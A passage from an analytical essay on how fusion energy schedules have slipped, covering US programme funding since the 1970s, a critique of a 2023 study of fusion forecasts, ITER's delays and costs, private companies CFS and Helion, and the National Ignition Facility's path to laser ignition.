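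Congress was often more ambitious than the agencies. In 1976 ERDA told its oversight committee that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010, because the administration had chosen a slower pace. The committee called this slippage "unacceptable" and added money. In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor and authorised the spending to meet it. President Carter signed the Act in October, but Congress never appropriated the amounts it authorised. Oil prices and interest in fusion both fell in the 1980s.

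Spending has risen since then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, DOE's fusion programme had a budget of $790 million in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that is still a little over half of the 1978 budget.

### Was money the only thing missing?

By the 1990s the programme looked much like Logic I, the path that ERDA's planners had warned might never lead to a power plant. The 1998 date was promised only on a condition that wasn't met, so it isn't fair to count it as an ordinary missed forecast.

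There is also good evidence that money produced results while it lasted. Most of the progress of the 1980s came from machines that the government had started in the 1970s. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, argues that if the government had built the ignition machine proposed for the early 1990s, the machine would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. Dean knows the programme very well, but he chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan and later ran a fusion advocacy group, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether the plan would have worked.

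Nobody can test whether full funding would have produced a demonstration reactor by 1998, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

First, the planners were extrapolating a long way. Nuclei in the tokamaks of 1976 were at 6 to 17 million degrees, and a reactor needed over 100 million. Experiments with beam heating used about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100. Dean and five other physicists had warned in a 1974 government report that nobody could be sure of extrapolating this far without understanding how heat escapes from the plasma, according to *Two Historic Fusion Documents Published* (2001), a notice about that report and the 1976 plan. Confinement then got worse as physicists added more heating, and in 1990 the advisory committee still listed this first among the unresolved physics questions. Physicists also had good luck that the planners could not have scheduled. Experiments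 on ASDEX, a German tokamak, led to the discovery of a mode of operation with better confinement, which eventually doubled JET's performance.

TFTR is also some evidence about the schedule, since the government did pay to build it. It started late, did not burn tritium until more than a decade after its scheduled first operation, and never reached break-even. Budget cuts in the 1980s may have delayed the tritium runs, but they don't explain the low gain very well.

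Materials and blankets were further behind than the plasma. The planners listed 21 areas where a demonstration reactor needed results, and only four were in plasma physics. In 1990 the advisory committee was still asking for a neutron source to test materials and work on blankets that could breed tritium. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy still names structural materials, blankets and the fuel cycle among fusion's core challenges. More money would have helped, but materials tests take years because the damage builds up slowly.

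Other countries did not cut their fusion budgets in the same way, but they don't have a demonstration reactor either. ERDA's planners estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976. By 1990 Japan was spending about as much as the United States, and Europe was spending more. If the US share was a third throughout, a crude estimate of world spending between 1978 and 1998 is $14 billion in 1978 dollars, close to the full cost of Logic III. That money achieved less than it could have in a single programme because the programmes duplicated each other's work. The United States, Europe and Japan each built a large tokamak of the same generation, and none of them then had enough money for the next one.

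Finally, slow progress made the budget easier to cut, and the cuts then slowed progress further. In the early 1980s DOE officials said that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, which alarmed the House committee that decided their funding. Rowberg sees this as a turning point, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates and began to treat fusion as a science programme. By 1996 the chairman of a House subcommittee was complaining about a "40-year, $14 billion" programme that ignored budget realities, as reported in AIP's *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996).

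With the full Logic III budget, the United States would probably have had a machine well beyond TFTR in the 1990s. A demonstration reactor in 1998 seems unlikely, because the schedule required nearly every machine to work well soon after it was switched on.

### The plans of 1990

Two groups proposed new schedules in 1990. In March, Baldwin and colleagues, including Dean, proposed a demonstration reactor in about 2020, with budgets of $600 million a year from the mid-1990s. In September, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee recommended a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. DOE adopted these dates in place of the older ones.

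In 1976, the reference date for a demonstration reactor was 22 years away. Fourteen years later, in the advisory committee's plan, it was 35 years away. The drift rate is therefore (35 − 22) ÷ 14 ≈ +0.9, which means that the time remaining grew by about 0.9 years per year and the date itself moved back by almost two years per year, on average.

The estimated remaining cost fell even though the schedule had lengthened. In 1990 dollars, the planners of 1976 had expected to spend another $33 billion. By 1990 the government had spent about $8 billion of that, and Baldwin and colleagues put the remaining cost at $18 billion. They attributed the lower total to a more focused plan in which other countries would share the cost, so it doesn't show that the problem had become easier. But the lower total does suggest that much of the added delay came from assuming smaller annual budgets. Spending under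 Logic III peaks at about $2 billion a year in 1990 dollars, more than three times what Baldwin and colleagues were asking for.

The committee asked for a budget that would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, in constant dollars. It also proposed a cheaper budget that would reach $470 million, but warned that this would probably delay the demonstration plant past 2025. From 1992 to 1996 the programme received about 54 percent of the recommended budget and 66 percent of the cheaper one. The 1996 budget was worth $206 million, a third of the recommendation. DOE cancelled the ignition machine in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Congress withdrew the United States from ITER, which was supposed to do the engineering tests.

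In its budget request for 1996, the Department of Energy kept 2025 and 2040 as its target dates, but said that budgets might delay them and that it was re-evaluating them. By 2000 it had no target date.

No demonstration plant was operating at the end of 2025, so the slip ratio for the 1990 plan is at least 36 ÷ 35 = 1.03 in 2026. The ratio for the 1998 date in the 1976 plan is at least 50 ÷ 22 = 2.3. The 2040 date isn't due yet. The 1990 plan turned out to be no better a test of whether planners can schedule fusion than the 1976 plan, because Congress again withheld the money. But it does show that planners who keep making dates conditional on large budget increases should also forecast whether they will get them.

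### Forty-five statements about fusion

The old joke that fusion is always 30 years away implies a drift rate of 0. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from 60 years in the field that the promised wait for a reactor was always about as long as the research had already lasted, which would be a worse drift rate of +1. He suggests that fusion can't improve through quick trial and error, as spacecraft engines did, because each useful test is so large and expensive.

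In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to check the joke that fusion is always decades away against the literature. They collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how far away fusion was, and separated estimates for the first plant to supply electricity from those for the first commercial plant. They then fitted a straight line to each group, using the slope as the rate at which the estimates drifted.

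| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per year | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| p-value | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Share of variation explained | 7% | 8% |

One sentence of the article swaps these slopes, giving −0.43 for first electricity and −0.25 for commercial plants. The table in its appendix is right, because its slopes and intercepts predict a wait in 2022 of 21 years for first electricity and 34 years for commercial plants, and commercial plants should come later than demonstrations.

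Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, because both slopes are negative. But neither slope differs significantly from zero, so the straight lines don't rule out the joke. They are better evidence that the dates have not held. If the dates had held, the slope would be −1, which is almost four standard errors from the slope for demonstration plants and almost two from the slope for commercial plants.

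The lines are useless for predicting when fusion will arrive. Extending them until the wait reaches zero puts the first commercial plant in 2100 and the first demonstration plant in 2105, even though the demonstration plant is supposed to come first.

A bigger problem is that Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts, on the grounds that an author who repeats one probably shares the sentiment. At least 11 of the 26 estimates for commercial plants are versions of "fusion is always 50 years away". They took one of these from a book whose author wanted to dispel that notion, and recorded it as a forecast of 50 years. Refitting the line to the other 15 estimates gives a slope of about −0.6, which still isn't significantly different from zero.

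Some of the serious entries aren't forecasts either. The list includes a 2005 prediction that a demonstration plant was 20 years away, taken from the published version of Dean's history. Dean was describing the 2025 target that the advisory committee had recommended in 1990, and he went on to explain that it was never funded. Another entry gives a forecast of eight years, based on a statement that most fusion companies don't expect to power a grid until the 2030s "at the earliest".

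Takeda and colleagues prefer a curved fit, which is statistically significant. On this curve, the first fusion electricity was 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. The drift rate was therefore about +0.9 in the first decade, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. The early part of the curve is poorly supported, since the list has only one pre-2000 estimate for a demonstration plant.

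Takeda and colleagues describe the last decade as a period of accelerating progress, but the decade's drift rate of −1 only means that the expected date stopped moving, at about 2040. Even this may partly reflect the early dates given by private companies, which appear only in the later entries.

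## ITER and the private fusion machines

ITER, the international tokamak that was supposed to do the engineering tests in the 1990 US plan, is still under construction in southern France. The 2006 schedule put its first operation ten years away, and so did the 2024 schedule. Private companies are building much smaller machines and promise results sooner. Their dates have also slipped, but so far by a few years rather than decades.

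### One machine from seven members

ITER's main goal is a fusion gain (*Q*) of at least 10, which means producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds at a time. JET holds the tokamak record, with a gain of about 0.6. ITER will not generate electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run, which is more than a power plant could make from 500 megawatts of heat.

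ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe pays almost half the cost of construction, and the other six share the rest equally, at about 9 percent each. Members contribute mostly by making parts. This gives companies in every member country experience of building fusion machines, but parts from different continents must then fit together to within millimetres.

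ITER's vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber around the plasma, consists of nine sectors. Europe was originally going to make seven and Korea two, but in 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's. At the site, workers attach heat-shield panels from Korea and two magnet coils from Europe or Japan to each 440-tonne sector. A crane then lowers the resulting module, which weighs about 1,100 tonnes, into a pit 30 metres deep. Workers can close the ring only when all nine modules are in place, so one late or faulty sector can delay the whole machine.

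### Schedules and costs

The dates in the table come mostly from the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The first and fourth cost figures come from *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026), a news report on the EU's fusion strategy.

| Schedule of | First operation due | Years away | Estimated construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
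| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | €5.9 billion |
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 | about €15 billion (2010) |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 | no new figure |
| 2016 | 2025; deuterium–tritium in 2035 | 9 | about €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034; deuterium–tritium in 2039 | 10 | another €5 billion |

If ITER keeps to its current date, its slip ratio for first operation, counted from 2006, will be (2034 − 2006) ÷ (2016 − 2006) = 2.8. As of 2026, the ratio is already at least 2.0. World Nuclear News gives the original date as 2018, which would lower the projected ratio from 2.8 to 2.3.

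These ratios are approximate. They overstate the delay to useful research because the brief test planned for 2025 would have used a current of only 100,000 amperes. The 2034 machine will already have its divertor, which removes heat and exhaust from the plasma, and the blocks that shield the vessel, and it will work up to 15 million amperes over a 27-month run. Deuterium–tritium operation means much the same in both plans, and its ratio from 2016 is 23 ÷ 19 = 1.2. Work with that fuel would only start in 2039, and a gain of 10 would come later.

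Between 2006 and 2024 ITER's drift rate was 0, as in the joke about fusion.

ITER's total cost is uncertain. Pietro Barabaschi, its director-general, declined to give a figure in 2024 because members contribute parts, which complicates the calculation. Adding the extra €5 billion he gave to the 2016 estimate makes about €25 billion, more than four times the original figure. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by less than 50% between 2006 and 2024, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

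Europe's bill for ITER is now larger than the 2016 estimate for the whole machine. The EU's auditors put Europe's bill at €25.8 billion in October 2025, an increase of €4.2 billion, according to Feore. An earlier European total of €21.2 billion, reported by Science|Business, also covered operation until 2035 and later decommissioning, so these figures are not comparable with the construction costs in the table.

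### Why ITER is late

Barabaschi explained the latest delay at a press conference in July 2024. ITER's summary attributes it to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality in design and manufacturing, and overly optimistic planning. Science|Business's *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) quotes him as saying that some of the difficulties "could have been foreseen a little bit better".

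ITER had already moved first operation from 2016 to 2025 before the pandemic, so half of the 18-year delay had other causes. The pandemic did close factories, delay shipping and make it hard to inspect parts. But the project publicly gave up on the 2025 date in October 2020, only about seven months after the first lockdowns in Europe, so that date seems unlikely to have held even without the pandemic.

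Faulty parts delayed ITER considerably. Engineers found cracks in the pipes that cool the heat shields. Workers installed the first module in May 2022 but later had to remove it for repair. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator also briefly stopped assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding.

Some of ITER's problems were organisational and much older. An independent report in 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and recommended overhauling its management.

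The design changes are partly a result of the delay, and some of the time between 2025 and 2034 went into making the machine better and its start safer. Once the 2025 date could not be met, managers could wait for parts that would not have been ready for the original test, and they added heating equipment and more time for testing. They also changed the wall facing the plasma from beryllium to tungsten, which power plants are more likely to use. *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024) also describes a concession to the regulator. The first deuterium–tritium phase will aim for a gain of 10 but produce only about 1 percent of the neutrons that the project specified, so that engineers can measure where the radiation goes before they run the machine harder.

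Barabaschi took over in October 2022, after most of these problems had appeared. He has little reason to defend the old schedule and some reason to make it look bad, but the earlier history supports his account. None of the causes he gives involves plasma physics, but ITER has not made a plasma yet, so any surprises from the physics are still to come.

### Ahead of which schedule?

Assembly went well in 2026. Europe delivered its last vacuum vessel sector in October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). On 25 and 26 November, workers lowered the seventh of the nine modules between two others, with about 5 centimetres to spare on each side. According to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, and the last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

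The 2024 baseline scheduled the last module for December 2027, three and a half years after the plan was made. ITER (2026) now expects it in mid-2027, six months ahead of that schedule. It would then have taken three years, a slip ratio of 0.86. ITER is still about nine years behind its 2016 baseline, under which the whole ring should have been closed and holding a plasma by the end of 2025.

Assembly of ITER's modules has become faster. ITER (2025) reports that the module installed in April 2025 took a little over 6 months to put together, compared with 18 months for the one from 2022. The same press release mentions the earlier failed attempt but leaves it out of the count, calling the 2025 module the first of nine.

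Much of the gain came from repeating the same job, but workers must next weld the nine sectors into a single ring, which they will do only once. Six months is also a small reserve when research operations start more than seven years from now.

### Two companies' dates

Dozens of private companies are also trying to build fusion machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised the most money, about $4 billion (Dina, 2026, *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*). It is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. Helion, near Seattle, has a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity. It has built a prototype called Polaris and is working on a power plant called Orion.

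| | First promise | Date now | What exists | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | *Q* above 1 in 2025 | 2027 | both halves of the tokamak; 13 main coils tested | any plasma |
| Polaris | net electricity as soon as 2024 | no date | a working prototype | net electricity |
| Orion | electricity for Microsoft in 2028 | "initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 | an assembly building | the whole power plant |

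CFS gave the 2025 date in 2021, when it raised $1.8 billion. If SPARC reaches a gain of 1 in 2027, it will have taken six years instead of the planned four, a slip ratio of 1.5, which is ordinary for a new kind of hardware. Helion also announced its Polaris target in 2021. Net electricity will take at least five years instead of the planned three, a ratio of at least 1.7.

### How stronger magnets shrink a tokamak

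A magnetic field exerts a pressure proportional to the square of its strength, *B*². A tokamak can hold a plasma at only a few percent of that pressure before the plasma becomes unstable, so the highest plasma pressure also grows with *B*². Fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so at a given temperature, doubling the plasma pressure quadruples the fusion power. The power available from each cubic metre of plasma therefore grows with *B*⁴, and doubling the field gives 16 times as much.

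At the centre of the plasma, the field will be 5.3 tesla in ITER and up to 12.2 tesla in SPARC. (ITER also describes its magnets as operating at 12 tesla, but that is the field at the coils, where it is strongest.) The gain in power per cubic metre could be as much as

(12.2 ÷ 5.3)⁴ ≈ 28.

SPARC's designers plan to use only part of this, to stay further below the pressure limit. They expect up to 140 megawatts from about 20 cubic metres of plasma, while ITER should produce 500 megawatts from about 830. SPARC would therefore produce at most roughly 12 times as much power per cubic metre. A stronger field also makes the particles spiral in tighter circles, so a small plasma can hold its heat longer.

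ITER could not have used such a strong field. Its coils are made of niobium alloys that carry current without resistance when cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, but stop doing so in fields much stronger than ITER's. Newer materials known as high-temperature superconductors still work in fields above 20 tesla and at about 20 degrees above absolute zero. Manufacturers make them as thin tapes, but could not supply useful quantities when ITER's members revised its design in 2001.

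A smaller machine needs less steel and fewer suppliers, and a single company can pay for it. Its builders can also finish it soon enough to use what they learn in the next one. SPARC would take about six years from the 2021 plan to its main result, compared with 28 years from ITER's founding to its first operation.

High magnetic fields have drawbacks too. At 20 tesla, the magnetic pressure on a coil is about 1,600 atmospheres, nearly three times as much as at 12 tesla. A small machine also has less wall area to absorb the heat.

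### SPARC

CFS started with the magnets, which reviewers of its early plans had thought the most doubtful part. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's site, describes successful tests of a large steady magnet in 2021 and a pulsed one in 2024. By August 2026 the company had tested 13 of SPARC's main coils and found them nearly identical.

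CFS was sensible to test the magnets first, because if they had failed, it would have found out before paying for the rest of the machine. The planners of 1976, by contrast, had scheduled each new reactor to begin before the previous one had run.

The company's argument about the physics is also fairly good. Its engineers designed SPARC for a gain above 10 but promise only a gain above 1, so the plasma can perform much worse than expected and still reach the goal. They could run the magnets at full strength with ordinary confinement, or at lower strength in the better confinement mode that physicists discovered on ASDEX. Going from JET's gain of 0.6 to a gain above 1 is a much smaller step than the one the 1976 planners had to take.

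But nobody has run a tokamak plasma at 12 tesla with these magnets, and the machine could fail even if the coils work. In August Shankland expected operation to start "in coming months", with simple plasmas first. Even a complete success would leave much of a power plant untested, because SPARC's pulses will last about ten seconds and it has no blanket to breed tritium. CFS plans to address both limits in ARC, the power plant it wants to build in Virginia in the early 2030s.

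### Helion's contract with Microsoft

In Helion's machine, magnets fire two rings of plasma at each other from opposite ends of a tube at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The rings merge, and magnets squeeze them until nuclei fuse. The hot plasma then expands against the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the plant needs no steam turbine.

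Helion says it can recover more than 95 percent of the electricity this way, which would make net electricity much easier to achieve. Suppose each pulse puts 50 megajoules into the plasma, the most that Polaris can store. If the coils recover 95 percent of all the energy in the plasma, fusion has to add only about 2.6 megajoules to break even, since 0.95 × 52.6 ≈ 50. At 85 percent, which is closer to what the company's models suggest for the plasma's energy, fusion has to add about 8.8 megajoules, more than three times as much.

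Helion says its Polaris machine has reached 150 million degrees and produced fusion from deuterium and tritium. No published results show that it has produced net electricity. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion has lowered the goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Helion said the old term was not well defined, but every fusion developer is trying to produce more electricity than its machine uses, and that goal seems clear enough.

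Helion has also changed how it describes its 2028 target for Orion. In the summer of 2025 it said it would supply Microsoft with electricity that year. On its website it now promises "initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, who runs its public affairs, told a conference that there was "no universe" in which Orion would run at its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of that year. It isn't clear whether beginning operations includes supplying any electricity, so Helion might meet its deadline without selling any.

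The contract makes the date more serious than most, because Helion must pay penalties for missing it. Construction is well under way, and World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports that Orion received two state licences in June. But Helion is building the plant before it has settled the design of the machine inside. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported three years before the deadline that the company was building a testbed less than an eighth the size of Polaris, because work on earlier prototypes had not fully answered some basic questions about how the rings form and merge.

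Several plasma physicists doubt that the method can work. John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who later split with the company, thinks that colliding the rings so fast makes them unstable, so they fall apart too early. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough relies on outdated models and that the pulses end before many instabilities can grow.

Another objection is that collisions constantly pass heat from the nuclei to the electrons, which take up energy without fusing. Helion's plan requires the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, and a group led by Karl Lackner of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics calculates that this heat transfer makes the requirements "much more demanding" than Helion assumed. Helion again answers that its pulses are fast enough. Another physicist, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions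 seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude", though he says he is a pessimist about fusion companies in general.

Both of Helion's replies depend on timing, which it could support with measurements from Polaris, but it publishes very little about how its plasmas perform. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sees direct recovery of electricity as a real advantage if it works, but says the company's progress is hard to assess without more data. CFS has been more open, and in June 2026 it announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Without comparable evidence, Helion's 2028 date is best treated as a target, and full power by 2030 looks unlikely.

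### From a working machine to a commercial one

John Holdren, a physicist who advised President Obama on science, would bet against any successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated 2026), he points out that JET's best run in 2023 would have yielded about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the machine drew about 500 megawatts, roughly 70 times as much.

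The factor of 70 is a poor guide to SPARC, because JET's copper coils used far more power than superconducting coils do. Holdren also says he has not followed fusion closely since 2017. His other objections, about neutron damage, tritium and the cost of building a plant, don't depend on JET, and stronger magnets would not remove them.

Barabaschi is also "very sceptical" of the private timelines. In 2024 he said that even if fusion were already proven, he did not believe anyone could deploy it commercially by 2040. As head of ITER, he isn't neutral about companies that promise to overtake it. Carter is more hopeful and thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s, though not for any company working alone.

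These forecasts are compatible with CFS's date for SPARC, because the company could reach a gain above 1 in 2027 and Holdren could still win his bet.

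## Laser fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the only fusion experiment that has reached a gain above 1. It uses lasers instead of magnets, and it reached that gain in December 2022, ten years after its deadline. The US government had paid for the laser, and by 2012 it worked as designed, so lack of money doesn't explain the delay. But the fuel did not behave as Livermore's computer models had predicted.

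### How the facility works

A tokamak holds a thin plasma for seconds or longer. NIF instead squeezes a tiny amount of fuel so hard that some of it fuses in about 10 trillionths of a second, before it flies apart. Physicists call this inertial confinement because only the fuel's inertia holds it together.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes the steps towards ignition. The facility's 192 laser beams enter a small hollow gold cylinder and heat its inside wall, which gives off X-rays. A peppercorn-sized capsule in the middle of the cylinder is lined with frozen deuterium and tritium. The X-rays heat the capsule until its outer surface blasts off like rocket exhaust, driving the rest of the shell inwards. The capsule has to shrink about 40,000-fold in volume, or 34-fold in diameter, and stay almost perfectly round.

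Fusion starts in the centre, where the fuel is hottest. The fuel ignites if the helium nuclei produced by fusion heat it faster than it loses energy, and fusion then spreads outwards. NIF's managers used a simpler test of ignition, a gain of at least 1, meaning that the fusion energy at least equals the energy of the laser light. This measure excludes the electricity needed to make the light.

Fusion heats the fuel, and hotter fuel fuses faster, so the energy released depends steeply on the quality of the implosion. An implosion that is slightly too slow or lopsided releases almost no energy.

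### Building the laser

The Department of Energy's original baseline, approved in 1995, was to complete the laser in 2002 for about $2.1 billion, including supporting research. Livermore finished the laser in March 2009 for $3.5 billion. The project took 14 years instead of 7, a slip ratio of 2.0.

GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) attributes the delays and extra costs known by then to poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the Department of Energy. The budget included too little for contingencies, and the project manager had little experience of large projects. The head of Livermore's laser programmes kept telling Congress that the work was on time and within budget while he was receiving briefings about serious problems.

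According to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, Livermore's facility also had almost none of the measuring instruments it needed for ignition experiments when it was officially completed. Installing and testing equipment took up about half of the first three years.

The delay in building the laser had little to do with fusion physics, but the later delay in reaching ignition did. Livermore originally expected ignition by 2003, a year after the laser was due to be finished, but it came almost 14 years after the laser was actually finished.

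### The campaign to ignite by 2012

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, pays for NIF mainly to study weapons without exploding them. In June 2005 the NNSA and the laboratories adopted a plan for the National Ignition Campaign, with ignition due by September 2011 at a cost of $1.6 billion. By August 2008 they had moved the date to September 2012 and raised the cost to more than $2 billion.

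JASON, an outside group of scientists that advises the US government, judged in 2005 that ignition in 2010 was possible but unlikely, and said much the same in 2009. Livermore's scientists were more confident and planned their first attempt with 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules of laser energy, although NIF could deliver 1.8, because they thought better targets had made the extra energy unnecessary.

The laser exceeded its design energy and power in July 2012, but the campaign's best shots released only about 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 1/500 of the laser energy.

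Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) lists 84 of 86 major milestones as complete. The two missed milestones were ignition and the step before it, limited self-heating. NNSA had also moved a third difficult milestone, a shot releasing 5 megajoules, out of the campaign during its final year. Most of the milestones covered equipment and preparation, so the 98 percent completion rate indicates very little about whether the campaign succeeded.

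### What the models got wrong

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), the government's summary of ten outside experts' views, reports that simulations had predicted these targets would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially. In *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign*, Lindl, Moses and colleagues (2012), who worked on the campaign, reported yields three to five times lower than calculated. The best shots fell short of ignition by a factor of several hundred, but Lindl and colleagues estimated that about five times the yield would have been enough for self-heating to take over in the fuel.

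Part of the problem was asymmetry in the compressed fuel, which neutron measurements suggested was thicker at the top and bottom than around the middle. When the shell is uneven, some of its kinetic energy pushes fuel sideways instead of heating the centre. Nuclear News (2013), which summarised the official final review of December 2012, reports that no more than a third of the expected kinetic energy became heat in the centre.

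Mixing was also much worse than expected. Small bumps on the capsule grow as it accelerates, until bits of the shell mix into the fuel and cool it. The designers wanted the shell to reach 370 kilometres a second and expected mixing to stay under control until only 0.28 milligrams of the shell remained. In the experiments, yields dropped sharply above about 300 kilometres a second, when less than 0.40 milligrams remained. A thicker shell would resist mixing but need more energy to reach the same speed.

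The third problem was scattered laser light. The heated gold gives off a plasma, which can scatter light back out of the cylinder or from one beam into another. Early experiments at 1.2 megajoules lost 6 percent of the laser energy this way, well below the limit of 15 percent, but by 2012 the losses were about 16 percent. The X-rays also pushed the capsule less effectively than the models predicted. Physicists had to adjust the X-ray drive in their simulations by up to 60 percent to match the experiments, and still by about 20 percent after they improved their data on the capsule material.

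These problems interacted. The final review found that the campaign had met or nearly met each of its four targets for the implosion (speed, shape, mixing and how compressible the fuel stayed), but in different shots. Ignition required meeting all four in the same shot.

The risk that the models would fail was known before the experiments. Physicists had tested them on lasers with almost 100 times less energy, so applying them to NIF was a long extrapolation, like that of the 1976 tokamak planners. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) had already warned that the codes could not simulate the whole target in three dimensions. But as Lindl and colleagues point out, nobody could know before the experiments which parts of the physics would cause the most trouble.

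The forecasts made after the failure were not much better. In 2012, several reviewers were optimistic about ignition within a few years. AIP reports that by 2016 NNSA had gone from asking when NIF would reach ignition to asking whether it could do so at all with its existing equipment.

### From 2.5 kilojoules to 8.6 megajoules

Livermore's physicists first made the opening part of the laser pulse, called the foot, more powerful. This slowed the growth of bumps on the capsule but also made the fuel harder to compress. They accepted the lower compression in exchange for an implosion they could control. In 2013 these "high-foot" shots released up to about 17 kilojoules, seven times the campaign's best yield.

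They then replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones, which are denser and work with a shorter pulse. The largest improvement came from making the diamond capsules bigger, according to *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper from Pacific Fusion, a company developing a different kind of inertial fusion machine.

On 8 August 2021, a shot released more than 1.3 megajoules. *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition* (Hall, 2021) reports that this was 8 times the yield of experiments that spring and 25 times the record from 2018. Self-heating exceeded the losses, so the fuel ignited by the physicists' definition, but the gain of about 0.7 was too low to meet the campaign's definition.

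Over the following months, the team could not repeat the result. No attempt released much more than half as much energy, mainly because of tiny flaws in the capsules. The physicists then made the capsules thicker, so that flaws mattered less, and raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules. On 5 December 2022, the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules.

| Shot | Laser energy in (megajoules) | Fusion energy out (megajoules) | Gain |
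|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the campaign, 2012 | about 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The April 2025 shot still held the record in early 2026. It used a target design that had produced 5 megajoules in an earlier test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and more accurate delivery of the laser light. The 70 percent increase without a new design shows that the yield is still very sensitive to small imperfections.

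*National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that increasing damage to the optics has forced a temporary limit on laser energy, so higher yields may have to wait for repairs. In April 2026 NNSA approved an upgrade that will eventually raise the laser energy, giving the weapons programme as the reason (NNSA, 2026).

The models have improved, but ignition came before physicists had fully corrected them. In 2024, physicists were still working out why their codes predicted more X-rays than they measured, and they traced most of the difference to how the codes treated gold.

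### How late was ignition?

Measured from the campaign's original plan, the slip ratio for ignition is

(2022 − 2005) ÷ (2011 − 2005) = 17 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.8.

Livermore's older estimate, which put ignition in 2003, gives a higher ratio. Measured from the 1995 baseline, ignition took 27 years instead of 8, a ratio of 3.4, but that includes seven years of construction delay. We can separate out the physics by counting from July 2009, when target experiments began. The managers then had a little over three years until their deadline, and ignition took more than thirteen, or about four times as long.

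Better planning could have prevented some of the embarrassment, since JASON's doubts were public and the managers could have set a range of dates. But I don't think it could have produced the right date, because in 2005 nobody had the data to estimate how many rounds of experiments it would take to control mixing and asymmetry together.

NIF did have the chance to keep trying. Physicists could change the capsule or the laser pulse without rebuilding the machine, and about 60 instruments helped them work out why a shot had failed. Their funder, NNSA, also had another use for the laser. *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), a news story in optics.org, says that NNSA planned to give half of the shots in 2013 to weapons research and related physics and 40 percent to ignition. TFTR, the Princeton tokamak, had no such second purpose when it missed break-even. If NIF had been only an energy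 project, it might not have survived until 2022 either.

### Still far from a power plant

NIF draws roughly 300 megajoules of electricity from the grid for each shot. The December 2022 shot therefore released about 1 percent as much energy as the facility used, and the 2025 record shot about 3 percent. Pacific Fusion's paper gives 1.6 percent for NIF, which fits the 5.2-megajoule shot of 2024. The record shot yielded 8.6 megajoules, or about 2.4 kilowatt-hours, all as heat or radiation rather than electricity.

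More efficient lasers would help a great deal, because NIF turns less than 1 percent of its electricity into light on the target. Suppose a future laser manages 10 percent, and the plant converts 40 percent of its heat into electricity. The gain needed just to run the laser is then

1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4) = 25.

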